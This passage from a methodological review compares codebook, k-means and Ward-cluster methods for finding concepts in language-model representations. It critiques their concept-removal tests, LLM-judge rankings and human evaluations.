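The first term rewards codebook vectors that let the decoder recover the originals, and the second keeps each z close to its codebook vector. Each codebook vector follows a running average of the vectors assigned to it. After training, all words and sentences with the same codebook vector form one concept.

Learning the codebook is similar to k-means, which also assigns each vector to a nearby centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. The February version takes its starting codebook from k-means. The codebook method adds the encoder, the random choice during training and the decoder.

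*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* (June 2025) is an earlier paper by the same four researchers, with a more ambitious objective. It trains the decoder to predict a higher layer's vectors from a lower layer's, going from layer 8 to layer 12 in BERT and RoBERTa. Each layer of these models adds its result to a running vector, so neighbouring layers share much of their information. The researchers hope that predicting across layers will collapse this repeated information into a compact set of concepts. The loss has the same form, with the higher layer's vector as the target and a weight of 0.1 on the second term.

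The decoder in the cross-layer method receives z directly as well as the codebook vectors. It can therefore rebuild much of the higher layer without using the concepts, which weakens the argument that good reconstruction requires meaningful concepts. But removing the direct input made results worse in seven of nine settings, so it seems to help in practice.

Both studies tested BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning, and Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B with prompts alone, on film reviews, toxic comments and news topics. The single-layer codebook needs much less memory than LACOAT. At 200,000 vectors of 2,048 numbers, LACOAT needed around 300 GB, and it exceeded the 512 GB limit before reaching 300,000 vectors. The codebook needed around 50 GB at 300,000. It has no such advantage over k-means, which Hawasly and colleagues ran on 906,000 shorter vectors with 14 GB. The cross-layer study compares its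 computational requirements only with those of sparse autoencoders, using formulas rather than measurements.

### Two ways of removing a concept

Both codebook studies remove a concept by projection instead of subtraction. For a sentence vector x and a concept vector c, the result is

x − (x·c / ‖c‖²)·c

This removes the component of x in the direction of c, regardless of c's length, whereas subtraction removes all of c even if x contains less of it.

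Suppose, for example, that each sentence's vector has two numbers. The first is the same for all sentences, and the second is above 0 for positive reviews and below 0 for negative ones. A positive review could have the vector x = (10, 2).

| Concept vector c | After subtraction | After projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 3) | (0, −1), negative | (0.3, −0.9), negative |
| (5, 1.5), same direction but half as long | (5, 0.5), positive | (0.3, −0.9), negative |
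| (0, 3), sentiment only | (10, −1), negative | (10, 0), undecided |

Only the last projection leaves the review with no sentiment, which is what "removing the concept" suggests. In the first two rows, projection turns a positive review into a negative one because the concept vector has more sentiment relative to the common part than the review does. Removing all of the common part therefore takes away more sentiment than the review had.

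Codebook vectors in real models have a large part in common. In the cross-layer study, RoBERTa's codebook vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 for film reviews and 0.91 for news, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Removing any one of them therefore removes much of what they all share.

### Results of the removal tests

The same method can give quite different results on the same task, depending on the set-up. The table shows three tests of Ward clusters from RoBERTa on film reviews, all with K = 400.

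| Study | Layer | Removal | What makes the prediction afterwards | Reported loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues | 12 | Subtraction | RoBERTa's own classifier | 40.4 points |
| *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* | 12 | Projection | A linear probe | 41.4% |
| *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* | 8 | Projection | A probe with one hidden layer | 25.1 points |

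For toxicity, the cross-layer study also used K = 400, while Yu and colleagues used 600. These differences don't invalidate comparisons within a study, but they mean that LACOAT's published scores can't be compared with those of the codebooks.

In the cross-layer study, removing a codebook concept lowered accuracy more than removing a Ward cluster in 8 of 12 settings, though the difference was negligible in one of the 8. Ward clusters had the larger effect in all three Llama-2 settings. The study's headline result, a relative drop in accuracy of up to 93 per cent, comes from RoBERTa on film reviews, where removing a concept cut the probe's accuracy from 87.8 to 5.9 per cent.

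Lost information alone can't explain a fall in accuracy to 5.9 per cent, because a probe with no information about sentiment would be right about half the time on this task. To be wrong 94 per cent of the time, the probe needs a vector that clearly indicates the opposite class, as in the first two rows of the example. Once accuracy is below chance, a further drop is therefore not a sign of a more faithful concept.

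The study includes a useful control that removes some other codebook vector, one not assigned to the selected token.

| Model and task | Unchanged | Random direction removed | Other codebook vector removed | Assigned codebook vector removed | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8% | 81.9% | 62.0% | 5.9% | 50% |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | 91.2% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 61.3% | 50% |
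| RoBERTa, news topics | 72.8% | 68.8% | 28.6% | 9.9% | 25% |
| Qwen, film reviews | 87.3% | 87.5% | 70.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| Qwen, toxicity | 83.1% | 83.6% | 65.2% | 58.1% | 50% |
| Qwen, news topics | 88.8% | 88.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% | 25% |

Removing the assigned codebook vector hurt the probe more than removing an unrelated one in eight of the nine settings tested, including all three for BERT, which is evidence that the assignment matters. But on RoBERTa's news topics, removing an unrelated vector also brought the probe close to guessing, and in Qwen, removing any vector at all caused most of the damage on toxicity. The control also favours vectors far from the assigned one, so it doesn't show whether removing a near neighbour of the same class would do as much damage.

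In the February version of the single-layer study, the removal test and a panel of language models that judged the explanations gave nearly opposite results. The table shows how often each method came first in 12 combinations of model and task.

| Method | Largest loss after removal | Best average rank from the judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ward clusters (LACOAT) | 0 | 7 |
| K-means | 7 | 1 |
| Codebook | 5 | 4 |

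K-means beat LACOAT on the removal test in all 12 settings, although the k-means clusters often consisted of punctuation and function words. The researchers suggest that k-means places its centres in dense regions, where removal has a large effect even if the centre has no clear meaning. This explanation is plausible, but it applies equally to the five settings that the codebook won. The scores for k-means and the codebook were also the best of three random starts, while LACOAT had only one result.

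A later version changed the starting codebook and the encoder, and reported averages over several runs. The codebook changed the most predictions after projection in 6 settings, k-means in 4 and LACOAT in 2, with several near-ties. The codebook's roughly 400 concepts also changed more of Qwen's predictions than a sparse autoencoder's thousands of concepts did.

### What judges and readers made of the concepts

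In the February version, three language models served as judges and ranked the explanations for 50 inputs per task. They ranked LACOAT higher on toxicity and news, and the codebook higher on film reviews. For one story about Olympic swimming, LACOAT's cluster contained general sports terms such as "taekwondo" and "springboard", while the codebook's contained "freestyle" and "Thorpe".

In the later version, the codebook had the best average rank on all three tasks for BERT, though its lead over LACOAT on toxicity (1.72 against 1.75) is well within the variation between runs. The judges were instructed to prefer specific explanations to general topical overlap, and specificity is the quality the researchers claim for their own method. The prompt also has a field for each method's name, so the judges may have known which method produced each explanation.

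Four language models rated the cross-layer concepts on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The cross-layer codebook averaged 1.89 and Ward clusters averaged 1.68, both below "fair". The abstract reports that judges ranked the codebook first in 66.7 per cent of comparisons, but these comparisons are between two methods' average ratings, not between their ratings on individual inputs.

The cross-layer study also has the best-designed human test of the three. Fourteen people saw only a word cloud of the concept, without the review or the prediction, and had to guess whether the model had judged the review positive or negative. They guessed correctly 78 per cent of the time with the codebook and 54 per cent with Ward clusters, where chance is about 50. This design doesn't reward explanations that are pleasant but vague. But the test used only 19 reviews, so the difference amounts to between four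 and five reviews, however many people judged each one.

One review praised an actor's "decent imitation" of Marlon Brando, and RoBERTa wrongly classified it as negative. The word cloud contained "fake", "parody" and "ripped", which suggests the model associates imitation with negative sentiment. An analyst could check this by running the model on favourable reviews written with and without such words.

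The study also helps answer a question that Durrani and colleagues left open, whether a positive or negative cluster reflects the word or its sentence. In RoBERTa, "entertainment" received one codebook vector in a negative review and another in a positive one. Among the content words that the study could analyse, 76 per cent in RoBERTa and 32 per cent in BERT changed their most common codebook vector with the label of the review. These percentages have no random baseline, and a word that occurs only ten times could easily change by chance, but they suggest that many of RoBERTa's codes reflect the sentence.

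### What a drop in accuracy proves

If removing a direction lowers accuracy much more than suitable controls do, the classifier that reads the vector depends on something along that direction. Clustering alone can't show this.

Yu and colleagues used RoBERTa's own classifier, but the cross-layer study and the February version of the single-layer study trained probes on the vectors instead. A probe's errors show what the probe relied on, but the model may use the same vector differently. The cross-layer probe classified 87.8 per cent of film reviews correctly, compared with 96.3 per cent for RoBERTa, so the two don't work in the same way.

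A drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the words in the explanation describe what was removed. In one comparison, the cross-layer method reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews to 7.7 per cent with a codebook of 50 vectors and to 6.1 per cent with 400. The two codebooks would give a reader very different explanations, but the test results are nearly the same. The drop probably comes mostly from removing the sentiment that all these concepts contain, and much less from removing the narrower theme that a word cloud displays.

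The altered vector may also be unlike any the model produces from real text, in which case the model's behaviour on it is a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary input. Even if accuracy doesn't fall, the concept could still matter, because the same information may be available elsewhere in the vector. When the February study removed LACOAT's concepts from Llama-2 on news topics, accuracy rose by 7.8.

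Swapping one concept for another would be a sharper test than removing it. Suppose the proposed explanation for RoBERTa judging a review negative is the review's theme of imitation. An analyst could replace that cluster's mean with the mean of another negative cluster, such as one about poor acting. The prediction should stay negative, while anything in the model that depends on the theme itself should change. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they inserted a vector from an English model into a German one, and the German model gave the English model's answer. Such a swap should produce a particular new output, which random damage to a vector would rarely do.
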